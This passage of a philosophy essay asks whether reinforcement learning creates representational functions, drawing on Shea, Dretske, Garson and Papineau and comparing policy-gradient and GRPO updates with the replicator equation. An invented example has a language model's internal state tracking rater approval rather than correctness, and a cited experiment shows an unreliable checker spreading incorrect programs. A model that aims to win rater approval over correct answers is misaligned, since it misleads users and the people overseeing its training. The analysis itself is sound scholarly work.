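Shea begins with what he calls a task function, an outcome that a system produces robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and conditions. The outcome must also have a suitable history: natural selection or learning has reinforced it, it has helped the organism survive, or someone designed the system to produce it. Shea then asks which correlations between internal states and the world explain how the system succeeds at the task.

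Many correlations help to explain how the frog gets fed, but some do so only indirectly. The correlation between the frog's state and little black things explains it only if we add that little black things are often nutritious. The state's correlation with flies explains it without that addition. Shea calls this kind of explanation unmediated, and he holds that a state represents the condition whose correlation with it gives an unmediated explanation of success. The frog's state therefore represents a fly at a particular place, and it is wrong about the pellet.

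The rule still doesn't distinguish "fly" from "flying nutritious object", because both explain the frog's success equally well. Shea thinks we should not expect a mechanism as simple as the frog's to represent anything more precise. His rule does better than the two extremes that Lockery and Stich described, because it allows a state to be wrong without implying that the state represents only the cases that happened to bring success.

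Shea presents his account as a more general version of Dretske's. In Dretske's bird, the correlation existed before learning began, but Shea does not require this. He points out that when people train an artificial neural network, the correlations can develop at the same time as the behaviour. His account also covers systems in which many states interact to produce an output, whereas Dretske's applies most easily when a single state C causes M.

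### A thousand answers

An invented example makes the difference between these accounts easier to see. Suppose a language model answers factual questions during reinforcement learning. A human rater approves or rejects each answer, and the model's reward depends only on this verdict. A pattern of activity in the network, C, causes behavior M, in which the model states its answer confidently instead of hedging. C is active in 1,000 training episodes. The model's answer is correct in 900 of them, and the rater approves it in 990, including all 900 in which it is correct.

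| Answer | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 90 | 10 |

If C has the function of indicating that the answer is correct, it was in error 100 times. If it has the function of indicating that the rater will approve, it was in error only 10 times, because the rater approved 90 of the incorrect answers.

On Dretske's strict definition, C indicates neither correctness nor approval, because their probabilities given C are 0.9 and 0.99 rather than one. Blaming the exceptions on unusual background conditions does not help, because we could make C indicate either one by choosing which exceptions to excuse. C indicates approval if we set aside the 10 rejections because the rater was unusually alert, and correctness if we set aside all 100 incorrect answers because the questions were unusually hard. Dretske's account therefore has to use probabilities before it can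 apply to a network like this one.

Shea's looser relation also depends on what happens when C is not active. Suppose that, over all of training, 60% of answers are correct and 70% are approved. C then raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9 and the probability of approval from 0.7 to 0.99, so it carries information about both. If 90% of all the model's answers were correct, C would carry no information about correctness, even though 900 answers were correct when it was active.

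Neander's approach would probably favour neither candidate. The rater's approval comes after the answer, so C can't be responding to it. C might respond to something in the question, such as a familiar topic, that tends to occur with both correct answers and approved ones. In that case, C would be in error whenever it occurred without that feature, and the table doesn't show how often this happened.

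For accounts that tie content to success, what C represents depends on what counts as success. Suppose first that success means getting the reward. C's correlation with approval explains this success directly, whereas its correlation with correctness explains it only if we add that the rater usually approves correct answers. So Shea's rule favours approval as C's content.

Shea also offers a rough test for such cases, which is to see which correlation, when strengthened, most improves performance. If 50 of the 90 incorrect but approved answers became correct, C's correlation with correctness would grow stronger, but the model would get no more reward. If the rater instead approved the 10 rejected answers, with their mistakes uncorrected, the model would get the maximum reward. The test therefore also favours approval over correctness.

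Comparing C to the frog's state doesn't show that C represents correctness, even though most of the frog's meals came from flies and most of the model's rewards came from correct answers. The 90 incorrect answers earned the same reward as correct ones, so they helped make the model answer confidently when C was active, whereas black pellets never fed any frogs and so don't help to explain why frogs snap.

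The developers' intentions provide a stronger argument for correctness, since Shea allows design to create task functions. If the developers built the model to answer correctly, success means giving correct answers, and the test has the opposite result. Correcting 50 answers would improve the model's performance, but persuading the rater to accept 10 false ones would not.

Shea accepts that a system can have several task functions that conflict. In one of his examples, a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres in its brain. Pressing the lever acquires a task function through learning, although it does nothing to keep the rat alive. If the model likewise has one function from its training and another from its developers, C could be in error 10 times relative to the first and 100 times relative to the second. The 90 approved mistakes would be successes relative to the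 training function, but this alone would not give them the function of misleading the rater.

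## Is learning from reward a selection process that creates functions?

Dretske's account of recruitment assumes that learning from reward can create functions. According to the selected-effects theory, functions come from selection. So if a pigeon learns to peck a button for food, its pecking has a function of its own only if learning is also a kind of selection. Otherwise the function would have to come from somewhere else, such as the learning mechanism that pigeons evolved.

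Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, traces the comparison between learning from reward and natural selection to the psychologist B. F. Skinner in 1953. An animal tries out many behaviours, much as mutation produces many variants, and the consequences determine which of them become common. In the 1980s Millikan and Papineau used the comparison to explain functions that evolution could not have provided directly, such as that of a pigeon's pressing a button to get food, which its ancestors never did.

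It is hard to say what learning and evolution have in common without being so vague that almost anything would count as selection. Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, tried to do this for evolution, learning from reward and the immune system, where antibodies that fit an invading germ multiply. They define selection as a repeated cycle in which items copy themselves, the copies vary, and how each copy interacts with its surroundings affects how many further copies it produces.

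*Learning and Selection* (Kingsbury, 2008) applies this definition to the pigeon. At first the pigeon scratches the floor, wanders about and occasionally happens to peck the button. Only pecking the button brings food, so the pigeon gradually does more of that and less of everything else. Its behaviours vary and have different effects, and one becomes more common than the others because of its effects. This fits the definition if one peck can be a copy of another.

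### Is one peck a copy of another?

Kingsbury requires copying because she thinks far too much would count as selection without it. Suppose a beach is covered with rocks, some harder than others, and the waves gradually turn the softer ones into sand until only the hard ones are left. The rocks' differences affected how long they lasted, but a rock's hardness isn't for anything. Kingsbury calls this sorting, not selection. If rocks had offspring that inherited their hardness, and hard rocks had more offspring because they lasted longer, she would accept that hardness had a function.

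She doesn't have a complete definition of copying, but she proposes three conditions that B must meet in order to be a copy or descendant of A:

1. B shares some features with A.
2. B exists because of A.
3. B would lack some of these shared features if A had lacked them.

Meeting all three conditions isn't enough to make one thing a copy of another. Last week's food gave you the energy to get this week's food, and the two may be very similar, but this week's food is not a copy.

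The pigeon's peck at the button on Monday is like its peck on Tuesday. The first also helped to cause the second, because the food it earned made the pigeon more likely to peck the button again. If the pigeon had pecked the wall on Monday instead, it would have got no food and would have been less likely to peck the button on Tuesday.

But a pigeon's peck on Monday does not directly produce its peck on Tuesday. Some state inside the pigeon produces both, much as bone marrow produces red blood cells one after another, and nobody thinks the later cells are descendants of the earlier ones. Kingsbury raises this problem but doesn't think it is decisive, because a mother's heart does not directly produce her child's heart either. Hearts are the standard example of things that have functions because of selection, so any reasonable definition of copying has to include them, and it may then include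 pecks too. She concludes that operant conditioning "may well be" a selection process.

Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, is more confident. He counts the repetition of a rewarded behaviour as replication, so learning from reward meets the whole definition, but he says little to defend this step, which is the one in doubt. Baum, in *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, treats copying as only one way for something to recur, and says that selection occurs whenever some variants recur more than others. Pecking the button recurs more than scratching the floor, but a rock that outlasts its neighbours doesn't obviously recur at all. Baum's definition may therefore exclude the beach as a case of selection without requiring copies.

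Kingsbury is much less willing to apply the idea to human beliefs, which is what Papineau wanted to do. Papineau's example was a child who gets approval for saying "blue" while pointing at blue things. Kingsbury replies that infants can tell colours apart at four months, long before anyone could reward them for it, and that children don't need this kind of feedback to learn words.

Her own example is a gardener who spends five years learning to grow tomatoes. The gardener first finds that more acidic soil helps, and then that adding nutrients as well helps more. One could see the second hypothesis as a modified descendant of the first. But once the gardener has found the right method, the winning hypothesis stops producing descendants and only survives further tests, as a hard rock survives the waves. Many beliefs also don't involve trial and error. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital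 of France usually just believes it, without trying other answers first.

This matters a great deal for a general theory of human belief, but less for the case of the pigeon. If operant conditioning is a selection process, it can create functions even if people learn most of what they know in other ways.

### Survival without copies

Garson thinks the search for copies is unnecessary. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) defines a trait's function as whatever it did in the past that helped it reproduce more, or just last longer, than the alternatives in its population. Lasting longer, which Garson calls differential retention, is enough even if no member of the population makes copies.

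Garson argues that the reasons for accepting the original theory support this one equally well. Philosophers like the selected-effects theory because it distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait is there and allows for malfunction. He argues that a history of retention does the same, so limiting functions to things that reproduce is arbitrary.

Garson's main examples are synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells send signals to each other. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel deprived kittens of sight in one eye for the first few months of their lives. In normal cats, about 80% of the cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. In these kittens, most of the cells came to respond only to the open eye, and they did not respond to the other eye even after it was reopened. Kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept the normal proportion of cells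 that respond to both, so lack of use can't be the whole explanation. The synapses from the open eye must have displaced those from the closed one. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses acquired the function of carrying visual information, since they displaced their rivals by carrying it.

Garson does not think every synapse that grows stronger acquires a function. Neurons that are often active together tend to develop stronger connections, which make them more likely to be active together in future. But many things keep themselves going without having functions. Garson describes an example by the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a hose in a laboratory leaks poisonous gas and knocks out every scientist who tries to fix it. The leak persists because of its effects, but knocking out scientists is not its function. Garson therefore holds that a synapse acquires a function only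 if it gains strength over some other synapse.

Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, use this theory to explain learning from reward. They imagine a rat in a new place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of the rat's neurons responds to red things and another to blue things. Each has a synapse onto a third neuron, which makes the rat eat. The rat tries a red thing and gets food, then tries a blue thing and gets none. As a result, the synapse from the first neuron survives and the one from the second disappears.

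Garson and Papineau say the surviving synapse now has the function of making the rat feed, because that effect is why it survived. Its activity can therefore represent something about the rat's surroundings, although theories of content differ on whether the content is "edible" or "red". The same reasoning applies to longer pathways and to groups of synapses that strengthen together. Garson thinks Dretske never clearly explained what recruitment is or how brains do it, and offers this kind of selection as a realistic mechanism.

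Garson and Papineau don't claim that the surviving synapse reproduces. It might help its neuron obtain nutrients and form more synapses, but they compare this to a woman whose first child makes her so happy that she decides to have another, where the first child is a cause of the second but not its parent.

Garson and Papineau's evidence that brains work this way comes from research on dopamine, a chemical that neurons release as a signal. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would vigorously stimulate certain regions of their own brains through an electrode. A 2011 experiment showed that stimulating dopamine neurons in one part of the midbrain is enough to cause this behaviour. According to a widely accepted hypothesis, these neurons fire in bursts when a reward is unexpected, so their activity resembles the error term that DQN uses to learn video games. Garson and Papineau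 suggest that each burst reaches many synapses but strengthens only those that were active in producing the rewarded behaviour. They acknowledge that neuroscientists understand this step less well.

The research supports the claim that rewards strengthen particular synapses. It gives less support to the claim that synapses compete in this kind of learning, although some of the neuroscientists Garson and Papineau cite describe the process as competition. A synapse could grow stronger after a reward without any other synapse losing out.

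### What is wrong with the rocks?

Even if lasting longer can create functions without any copying, Garson argues that the rocks on the beach don't have functions, because selection only happens within a population. He defines a population as a group whose members affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing. How fast one rock wears away makes no difference to the others, so the rocks are not a population.

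The philosopher Karen Neander asked Garson about a pile of rocks that rub together in the waves, so the hard ones help wear down the soft ones. He replied that in a proper population, each member affects most of the others and not just its neighbours. He measured this by dividing the number of pairs that affect each other by the total number of pairs. Ten rocks in a pyramid, with four in the bottom row, form 45 pairs, but only 18 of these pairs are in contact, so the score is 0.4. When several nerve cells compete for one place on a muscle fibre, each one's success means failure for all the others, so the score is close to 1. Garson suggested that a population might need a score well over 0.5, though he admitted any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

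Critics soon gave examples of rocks that pass this test. In Peter Schulte's example, rocks smash into one another as they roll down a mountain, and in Brandon Conley's, they go round in a rock tumbler. In both cases, any rock can damage any other. Garson accepted in 2024 that his earlier answer had failed. He now says that the members of a population must be of the same type and must affect one another through their use of a common resource. Two mice running for the same food pellet meet this condition, because if one eats it, the other can't. Rocks in a tumbler don't meet it, because they damage each other without using up anything that the other rocks need.

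This is a better answer, but it may still assign functions to too many things. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues from competition between species that Garson's requirement of a single type does not solve the problem. Suppose one kind of plant grows taller than another and takes most of the light, so the shorter plants die. If both kinds count as the same type, perhaps because they live in the same way, whole plants could acquire functions by outlasting members of other species.

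Requiring copies doesn't avoid such cases either. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates ball bearings when they fall into certain gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so they become more common, but their smoothness has no function. Garson points out that those who insist on copying therefore also need a further restriction, and that the one he proposes could serve both theories.

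Garson's restriction also leaves it unclear whether the rat's surviving synapse has a function. As Garson and Papineau describe the case, the first synapse survives because food followed its activity, and the second disappears because no food followed. Each synapse's fate could depend entirely on its own results, in which case the two would not form a population, just as rocks scattered on a beach don't. In the kitten experiment, closing both eyes showed that a closed eye's synapses lose their place only when the other eye's synapses can take it. A similar experiment on the rat could test whether the synapse for blue things disappears even when no rewarded synapse shares its target. If it does, the surviving synapse has no function on Garson's theory, even though the rat has learned which things to eat.

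Competition between behaviours is easier to show. A pigeon has limited time and can't peck a button while it scratches the floor, so more of one behaviour means less of the other. Time is a common resource in Garson's sense. If behavioural tendencies can be members of a population, the pigeon's tendency to peck may acquire a function even if its synapses don't compete.

### Does evolution already supply the function?

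A learned behaviour might also have a derived function. Pigeons evolved a mechanism for learning from reward because it adapted their ancestors' behaviour to local conditions. On Millikan's theory, the behaviours this mechanism produces can get their functions from it, as a honeybee's dance gets its function from the mechanism that produces dances. Pecking the button could then have the function of getting food even if learning is not a kind of selection. Conley thinks this makes Garson's extension of the theory unnecessary, and Roloff notes that Garson concedes that derived functions might account for the functions of learned behaviours.

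Garson and Papineau also admit that the choice rarely matters in practice. Natural selection produced every familiar mechanism that selects within a lifetime, including the immune system, so learned traits have the same functions either way. Garson and Papineau already rely on derived functions to explain classical conditioning. When a dog learns that a bell comes before food, the new connection forms because two groups of neurons were active together, not because the connection had any useful effect.

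Garson objects that it can be unclear which mechanism a learned structure gets its function from. In people who read English, one region of the brain is especially active when they see words that follow English spelling rules. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced the region for this purpose. The region might get its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating or for tracking correlations in general, and Garson sees no obvious way to decide between them.

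Shea points out that derived functions can be specific or very vague. Infants probably evolved to learn people's faces, so when an infant learns to recognise someone, the result has the specific function of tracking that person. But classical conditioning is useful for learning almost any association, so a new association gets only the vague function of tracking something useful, at least until it affects behaviour and the behaviour brings rewards.

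Artiga thinks both sides are right about learning from reward. He suggests that rats inherited a rule like "do whatever gets reinforced". They did not evolve any rule about lights and levers, but a rat that follows the inherited rule will press a lever in one box and might turn somersaults in another. Artiga concludes that the evolved function of the learning mechanism is to let the animal acquire new functions, and that the animal's rewards determine which ones.

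He was responding to the philosopher Carolyn Price, who had argued that animals can learn the wrong thing, and that this would be impossible if learning itself determined what they are supposed to do. For example, suppose a mouse eats blackberries after acid rain has fallen on them, gets sick, and avoids blackberries from then on, although they are the most nutritious fruit in her diet. She learned this in the same way as another mouse learns to avoid a poisonous plant. It was a mistake because mice evolved this kind of learning to keep them away from poison, and here it kept her away from good food.

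Artiga agrees that mistakes in learning depend on inherited functions. For learning from reward, he thinks the inherited function is something like increasing the animal's fitness. A behaviour may fail to increase fitness and still have a new function acquired from its rewards.

If Artiga is right about the inherited rule, even someone who thinks that all learned functions are derived needs the history of rewards to say what a rat's lever pressing is for. The remaining dispute is whether that history could create a function without an evolved mechanism behind it.

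Garson and Papineau think drug addiction shows that learning from reward could create functions of its own. Cocaine and alcohol cause the release of dopamine without providing anything the body needs, such as food, and this strengthens whatever behaviour led to taking them. Garson and Papineau call this a "rogue" selection mechanism, an accidental by-product of the normal one. They find it natural to say that an addict's learned behaviour has the function of obtaining the drug. In their view, this function can't be derived from the normal mechanism, whose function is to produce behaviours that lead to biologically rewarding outcomes, because drug taking doesn't lead to such outcomes.

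This argument depends on how we describe the normal mechanism. If its function is to repeat whatever leads to food, warmth and similar benefits, drug seeking is not part of that function. But Artiga's rule was to do whatever gets reinforced, and he allows that the reinforcer might be the release of some chemical in the brain. On that description, the mechanism is supposed to produce drug seeking, whose function could then be derived from the mechanism's after all. One could also deny that drug seeking has any function and call it the result of a malfunction. The case therefore only weakly supports the claim that learning can create functions by itself.

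If Garson and Papineau are right about addiction, one reward system can have conflicting functions, because evolution shaped it to pursue food and sex while learning shaped it to pursue cocaine. Harriet Fagerberg considers such conflicts a reason to reject Garson's theory. Garson replies that the traditional theory allows them too, because natural selection can favour a trait at one level and oppose it at another. In water striders, for instance, selection may favour sexually aggressive males within a group but work against groups with many of them.

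### Functions from feedback alone

Shea treats learning from feedback as a separate source of functions, alongside natural selection and contributions to an organism's survival, so he does not need to settle whether learning is a kind of selection. An outcome can become a function through learning if feedback from producing it in the past has helped make the system disposed to produce it now. This does not require copies, a population or competition, and a single experience is sometimes enough.

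One of Shea's examples is a child who learns to clap because it makes a parent smile. The smiles encourage the child to clap and also teach the child when not to, such as at dinner. Shea says that the clapping acquires the function of making the parent smile, regardless of how smiles came to be rewarding. Similarly, people in experiments learn to press particular keys for points they can exchange for money. We can explain why someone presses a key by citing the points it earned, without explaining why people care about money.

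Shea's account excludes the gas leak and the rocks because neither learns or is an organism. But it does so by listing the processes that create functions, whereas Garson wants a single principle that explains why they do. Shea groups these processes because they tend to produce systems that reliably reach the same outcome in varied conditions, and he thinks it is useful to explain such systems by what their states represent. He isn't offering a general theory of biological function. His list won't satisfy someone who wants to know what functions are, but it may be all that a theory of representation needs.

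He also holds that a behaviour does not acquire a function if there was no systematic reason why it brought a reward. So although the bird learned from reward to turn in circles when it saw a blue tile, its turning did not acquire a function, because the food had fallen at those moments by chance.

Shea contrasts his view with theories that rely on evolution by imagining a monkey that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. At first, nothing it does has a function. But its movements begin to acquire functions as soon as it starts to learn from the results of reaching for grapes, or stays alive by eating them. If all learned functions had to derive from an evolved mechanism, this monkey would never acquire any, no matter how long it lived or how good it became at finding food.

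## Does the reinforcement learning update select among variants?

Neuroscientists only partly understand how a reward changes an animal's brain. In a neural network, the change follows a formula that engineers chose, so we can check whether that formula meets philosophers' requirements for a selection process.

### One step of the update

DQN, the system that learned Atari games, estimated how much reward each action would bring. Developers of language models mostly use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. These methods calculate each output's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward expected for that input. The algorithm then changes the weights slightly to make the output more likely if its advantage is positive, or less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage produces a larger change.

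Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, start from a rule of this form:

$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, A(a) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)$

The weights are $\theta$, the step size is $\eta$, and $A(a)$ is the advantage of output $a$. The policy gives $a$ the probability $\pi(a)$ for the current input. The gradient, the last part of the formula, lists the rate at which the logarithm of $\pi(a)$ changes as each weight increases.

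Suppose a network can answer a question in only two ways, one hedged and one confident. It has a score $y$ for each answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$\pi(a) = \dfrac{e^{y(a)}}{\sum_b e^{y(b)}}$

Both scores start at 0, so each answer has a probability of 0.5. The hedged answer receives a reward of 0.4 and the confident one receives 0.8. The average is 0.6, so the advantages are −0.2 and +0.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, the two scores are the network's only weights and the step size is 1.

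If the network gives the confident answer, the gradient is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for the confident score and −0.5 for the hedged score. Multiplying by the advantage of 0.2, we get a rise of 0.1 in the confident score and a fall of 0.1 in the hedged one. If the network gives the hedged answer, the negative advantage produces exactly the same two changes. The expected changes are therefore −0.1 and +0.1, and the confident answer's new probability is

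$\dfrac{e^{0.1}}{e^{0.1} + e^{-0.1}} \approx 0.55$

For any number of answers, the expected change in a score is the step size times

$\pi(a)\,[u(a) - \bar{u}]$

where $u(a)$ is the reward for answer $a$ and $\bar{u}$ is the average reward.

### The replicator equation

Evolutionary theorists use a very similar expression, called the replicator equation, to describe a population made up of several types:

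$\dot{\pi}(a) = \pi(a)\,[u(a) - \bar{u}]$

In this equation, $\pi(a)$ is a type's share of the population, $u(a)$ is its fitness, and the dot means the rate of change. A type's share grows, relative to its current size, at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. If half the beetles in a wood are green with a fitness of 0.8 and half are brown with a fitness of 0.4, the green share grows at a rate of 0.1.

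The right-hand side is the same in both cases, but in the policy-gradient update it gives the change in an answer's score, not in its probability. Softmax then converts the change in score into a change in probability, which makes rare answers grow more slowly. In the two-answer example, the confident answer's probability initially grows at a rate of 0.05, half the rate for the beetles. If the confident answer had started with a probability of 0.01, it would have grown about fifty times more slowly than the replicator equation implies.

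A modified method, the natural policy gradient, removes this difference. The plain gradient treats a change of 0.1 in any score as equally large. The natural gradient measures a change by how much it alters the probabilities, so it takes larger steps in the scores of rare answers. For a softmax policy with a separate score for each answer, the update has a simple form, which *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives. For a single question, it is

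$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) = \dfrac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\, e^{\eta u(a)}}{z}$

where $z$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, the confident answer rises from 0.5 to about 0.60.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) identifies this update with an older algorithm called multiplicative weights. Hennes and colleagues, who call that algorithm Hedge, describe its equivalence to the replicator equation in discrete steps. The link is easy to derive for very small steps. Under the natural gradient, each score changes at a rate equal to the answer's advantage. Softmax then makes each probability change at a rate of $\pi(a)$ times the difference between the answer's advantage and the average advantage. The average advantage is zero by definition, so this is the replicator equation.

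Under the replicator equation, a type with above-average fitness always becomes more common, but under the plain gradient it can become less common. Suppose the network has a third, excellent answer with a reward of 1.0 and a probability of only 1%, while the confident answer has a probability of 59% and the hedged one 40%. One natural-gradient step raises the excellent answer's probability to about 1.4%. One plain step lowers it to about 0.98%, because the confident answer's score rises much faster, which lowers the probability of both other answers.

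In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove that plain gradient ascent on a softmax over fixed options eventually drives the probability of every option with less than the highest reward towards zero. But this can take a long time, and the rewards may change first. Hennes and colleagues show this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails. The opponent chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, so the best fixed plan was always to choose tails. Hedge fell short of that plan by a nearly constant amount however long the game lasted. With the plain gradient, the shortfall grew with the length of the game, because tails had become rare by the time the opponent switched and its score therefore rose slowly.

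A real network computes the scores for all its answers from shared weights instead of storing each score separately, so an update that makes one answer more likely can also change the answers to other questions. The natural gradient also takes a lot of computation for a large network. The exact match with evolution therefore holds for a simplified model but not for language models as developers usually train them.

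It is not clear how much this matters, since none of philosophers' proposed definitions of selection requires the replicator equation. Satisfying the equation isn't enough for selection either. A detective who revises her opinion of several suspects multiplies each suspect's probability by how well he fits the new evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the same calculation as the natural-gradient update, but the suspects do not reproduce. Whether the update selects depends on what the variants are and why some of them become more common.

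### Scoring outputs against each other

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the method that looks most like competition. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the workhorse for improving the reasoning of language models, and DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break it down into four steps. The model produces several outputs for the same prompt, and a program or another model scores each of them. The algorithm then calculates each output's advantage by comparing its reward with the rest of the group:

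$A_i = \dfrac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, which measures how much they vary. The algorithm then applies the policy-gradient rule to every output in the group.

Suppose correct outputs earn 1 and incorrect ones earn 0. In a group with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a correct output has an advantage of 1.0. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the one correct output has an advantage of about 1.73. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives that, in general, a correct output has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the proportion of correct outputs in the group.

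| Rewards in the group | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

(The version of the standard deviation that *SPPO* (2026) uses, which divides by one less than the size of the group, would give 0.87 and 1.5 for a success in the last two rows.)

If every output in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the group gives the algorithm little to learn from. Natural selection likewise has no effect on a trait when all its variants do equally well.

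Rad and colleagues write that "GRPO is like a natural selection". Their equation for correct and incorrect outputs is the replicator equation with the extra slowing factor that comes with the plain gradient. Their experiment bears more directly on selection. They trained a language model with about 3 billion parameters to write Python programs, using a deliberately unreliable checker. Their theory predicts that correct programs will spread only if the checker accepts a larger proportion of correct programs than of incorrect ones. If it accepts 30% of correct programs and 50% of incorrect ones, for example, the incorrect programs should take over.

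As predicted, accuracy rose during training when the checker favoured correct programs and fell when it favoured incorrect ones. The only change was in which outputs earned rewards, and it reversed which outputs became more common. This is good evidence that outputs of a given kind become more common because of the rewards they earn, as a selected-effects function requires.

### Do the outputs form a population?

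Garson also requires the variants to belong to a population whose members affect one another. A GRPO group gets the highest possible score on the measure he first proposed. In all six pairs in a group of four, each output's reward affects the other's advantage. The advantages also add up to zero. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, they are about 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure.

Outputs compete in GRPO because one output's success reduces another's. One could object that this is only arithmetic, since the model produces each output independently and no output makes another better or worse. But students who sit an exam in separate rooms also compete if the teacher marks them on a curve.

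The interaction within the group may not be essential, though. Hennes and colleagues note that if an update takes every possible answer into account, subtracting the average reward from all of them does not change the resulting policy. The comparison with the average arises anyway, because the probabilities of the answers must add up to 1, so one answer can become more likely only if others become less likely. In the first example, the hedged answer became less likely when the network gave the confident one, even though there was no group and the network had not tried the hedged answer.

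This looks like the competition for a common resource that Garson now requires, and it resembles the competition for the pigeon's time and for places in the kitten's visual cortex. The competition is therefore present in policy-gradient training generally, whether or not the algorithm scores outputs in groups. It is less obvious what the competitors are.

### Outputs, dispositions and internal states

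The algorithm scores individual outputs, so they are the obvious candidates for selection. However, it normally discards them all, successful or not, once it has used their group for its updates. They could be selected only if later outputs counted as their copies, which raises Kingsbury's problem about whether one peck is a copy of another. A language model's answer may also run to thousands of words, and the exact same answer will almost never occur twice. Rad and colleagues deal with this by grouping outputs into recurring kinds of reasoning, but this makes the candidates kinds of reasoning rather than individual outputs.

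The second candidate is a disposition, such as the network's tendency to answer a certain kind of question confidently. Dispositions last from one update to the next and become stronger or weaker. Garson suggests that trial-and-error learning is best described as retaining one behavioural disposition over another, which would mean that it doesn't need copies.

Barzdukas and colleagues studied a model with clearly separate dispositions. They fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on 1,500 example answers from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Every question began with a label, A or B. Alice answered the A questions correctly and refused to answer the B questions, while Bob did the reverse. After this fine-tuning, the model began about half its answers with "I am Alice" and the other half with "I am Bob".

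The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement on A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The two sets differed only in the label, so the model had not lost the ability to answer the B questions. When the researchers trained it on B questions instead, it came to answer as Bob and refused the A questions.

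The model never saw a B question during the reinforcement stage, so refusing one could not have earned a reward. Refusals spread because they belonged to the same disposition as the correct answers to A questions, and in this they resemble the noise of the heart. If the Alice disposition acquired a function, it was to answer A questions correctly, or perhaps to earn the reward for doing so, and not to refuse B questions.

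A second experiment shows that a disposition can spread partly because it was common to begin with. The researchers used example answers to give a model three dispositions, which were to answer questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. The three dispositions supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples, respectively. They then trained the model on questions labelled 2025, on which the second and third dispositions do equally well. The second ended up accounting for 81% of the model's answers.

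The replicator equation keeps the ratio between equally fit types constant, so the second disposition would stay about three times as common as the third. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the plain gradient, the more common of two equally rewarded options pulls further ahead. Rad and colleagues find the same tendency in GRPO, where one kind of correct solution eventually displaces the others. So the second disposition's success over the third does not show that refusing questions from 2026 had any useful effect. Before attributing a function to a trait, we would need to know that it earned more reward than the alternatives, not only that it became more common during training.

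Both experiments used models that the researchers had built to contain separate dispositions. Barzdukas and colleagues call their set-up deliberately simple and artificial. The division was less clean when they distinguished two dispositions by whether the model reasoned in English or Chinese. After training on B questions, the model still occasionally reasoned in English on A questions and answered a few of them correctly. An ordinary language model's tendencies may blend much more than this.

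Internal states, such as Dretske's C, are the candidates that matter most for his account of recruitment. Suppose two internal states are equally active when the network gives its confident answer, and both have connections to both answers. With the numbers from the first example, each state's connection to the confident answer grows by 0.1, and neither increase weakens the other state's connection. This resembles the strengthening of connections between neurons that are often active together, which Garson does not think is enough to create functions.

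But each state's connection to the hedged answer also weakens by 0.1, so there is competition between the possible effects of one state, though not between different states. C could promote either answer, and it comes to promote the confident one because that answer earned more reward. This fits Dretske's description of recruitment rather well. It also gives C's connection to the confident answer a competing connection to outlast, as Garson's theory requires.

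C's accuracy affects the update only by affecting reward. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) argue more generally, in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, that internal representations in reinforcement learning succeed by helping to maximize reward, not by describing the world correctly. So if C's connection to the confident answer has a function, the effect that explains the connection's growth is getting rewarded.

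### Only one set of weights

The most serious objection to describing the update as selection is that nothing in the network corresponds to rival organisms. In evolution, many animals with different genes are alive at once, and some leave more offspring than others. During reinforcement learning, there is usually one set of weights. The algorithm calculates a direction and moves the weights along it, rather than building many slightly different networks, testing them and keeping the best. Engineers do have evolutionary methods that work that way, so describing gradient methods in the same terms looks like a mistake. The update might be closer to tuning a guitar, where turning a peg brings a string nearer to the right note without selecting among rival strings.

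The comparison with tuning suits supervised learning better than reinforcement learning. A guitarist who hears that a string is flat knows which way to turn the peg. If she got only a score out of ten after each attempt, she would have to try different positions and return to those that scored well.

The policy-gradient rule combines an advantage, which depends on how well the outputs the network tried turned out, with a gradient, which depends on how the network's weights affect the probability of an output. The gradient is the same whether the output was excellent or terrible, so it contains no information about which outputs are good. It makes later outputs resemble a rewarded one, which is roughly what heredity does in evolution.

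Defenders of selection can also reply to the objection that the population is inside the individual. A pigeon's tendencies to peck and to scratch compete within one brain. Similarly, one set of weights can contain a tendency to hedge and a tendency to be confident. On Garson's theory, it is enough that one of these tendencies outlasts the other because of what it does.

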